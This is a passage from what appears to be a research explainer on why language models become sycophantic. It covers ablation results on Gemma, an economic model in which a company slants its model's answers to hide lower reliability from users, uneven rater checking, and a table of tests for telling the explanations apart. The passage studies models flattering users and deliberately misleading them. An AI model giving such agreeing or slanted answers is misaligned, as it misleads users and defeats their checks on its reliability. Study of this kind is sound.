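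Copying helps when the user is right. Reducing Gemma's attention to the cue to a tenth of its original level removed 75% of the mistakes added by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy added by right ones. Fein and colleagues found the same trade-off in reward models.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (December 2026), economists Cheng and Reshidi propose an explanation of sycophancy in which nobody rewards agreement. They consider a company that advertises how reliable its model is. The model may be less reliable than advertised on the user's topic, and the company wants to hide the difference. The user judges reliability from the answers and sometimes checks them.

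If nobody checks a model's answers, the company's best policy is to exaggerate how far they differ from what users expect, which is the opposite of sycophancy. Suppose a user expects an investment to return 4%, and the model finds evidence that points to 8%. The model combines the two, giving the evidence more weight when it is more reliable. With a weight of 0.8 on the evidence, the advertised model would answer 7.2%. A less reliable model with a weight of 0.5 should answer 6%. Its honest answers therefore stay closer to what users expect, and over many questions this reveals that it is less reliable. The company can hide the difference by having the model exaggerate, answering about 6.5% in this case.

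Checking adds two costs. The total loss in reputation is

D(answers) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (answer − own estimate)²] / 2v

D(answers) measures how much the distribution of the model's answers differs from the advertised model's. α is the probability that the user checks an answer, v is the uncertainty the advertised model would have left after seeing the evidence, and E is an average over questions. D₀ is the average damage from one check when the weaker model answers honestly, which occurs because its honest answers tend to be further from the truth. In the investment example, D₀ is 0.29 on a log-odds scale.

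If users check every answer with the same probability, the company can't reduce the middle term by changing its answers. Cheng and Reshidi prove that the best policy in this case is still to exaggerate, but less. If users check surprising answers more often, moving an answer towards what the user expects avoids some checks. Moving it from a range where users check 90% of answers to one where they check 10% reduces the middle term by about 0.23. If checking rises steeply enough with surprise, the best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers.

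This theory has no experimental support. It assumes that a company chooses the best possible way to slant its model's answers, which is far from how anyone describes training. But a simpler version of the effect could arise from ordinary raters. If 20% of agreeing answers and 20% of correcting answers contain an error, and raters check 20% of the agreeing answers and 80% of the correcting ones, they will find errors in 4% of the agreeing answers and 16% of the correcting ones. They will then prefer agreeing answers on average, even if they don't like agreement itself, and a reward model will learn that bias just as if they did.

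### Telling the explanations apart

A preference for agreement, an easily learned feature and uneven checking can each produce the same sycophantic model. Changing the training data should distinguish these explanations. The entries below show what each explanation predicts for sycophancy if it is the only cause.

| Change to preference training | Raters like agreement | Agreement is easier to learn | Raters check surprises more |
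|---|---|---|---|
| Many more comparisons of the same kind | Remains | Shrinks | Remains |
| Raters check every answer equally | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| An answer key decides every comparison, but few users are wrong | Disappears | Remains | Disappears |
| Users imply their views, with the same labels as before | Remains, given enough data | Shrinks | Remains, given enough data |

The third row is the cleanest test of whether easy features matter, because its labels are perfect. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) comes close to this test. It added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some training responses, which made the phrase a strong but unreliable sign of quality. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model was generally less accurate than the alternatives, especially when many responses carried the phrase. But the phrase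 is the same whatever the user believes, so a model can learn it without detecting the user's opinion.

Differences between topics could also help distinguish the two accounts. Cheng and Reshidi present such differences as a distinctive prediction of their account, but the formula of Shapira and colleagues also implies them, because training changes a model's answers most where it was unsure. The accounts make different predictions for topics where the model knows almost nothing. Under Shapira and colleagues' account, biased rewards should have a large effect there. Under Cheng and Reshidi's, sycophancy disappears, since the model's own estimate already matches what the user expects and no adjustment is needed. To test this, researchers would have to compare the model's answers with its own belief rather than with the facts.

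None of the three explanations accounts for why the base model began to follow cues in chat format after training on 200 ordinary examples. No rater had compared its responses, and the new data had no cues that rewarded agreement. The behavior more likely comes from pretraining on human text, since people often repeat an answer that someone has just suggested. Researchers could test this by removing such exchanges from a small model's pretraining data and repeating the 200-example experiment.
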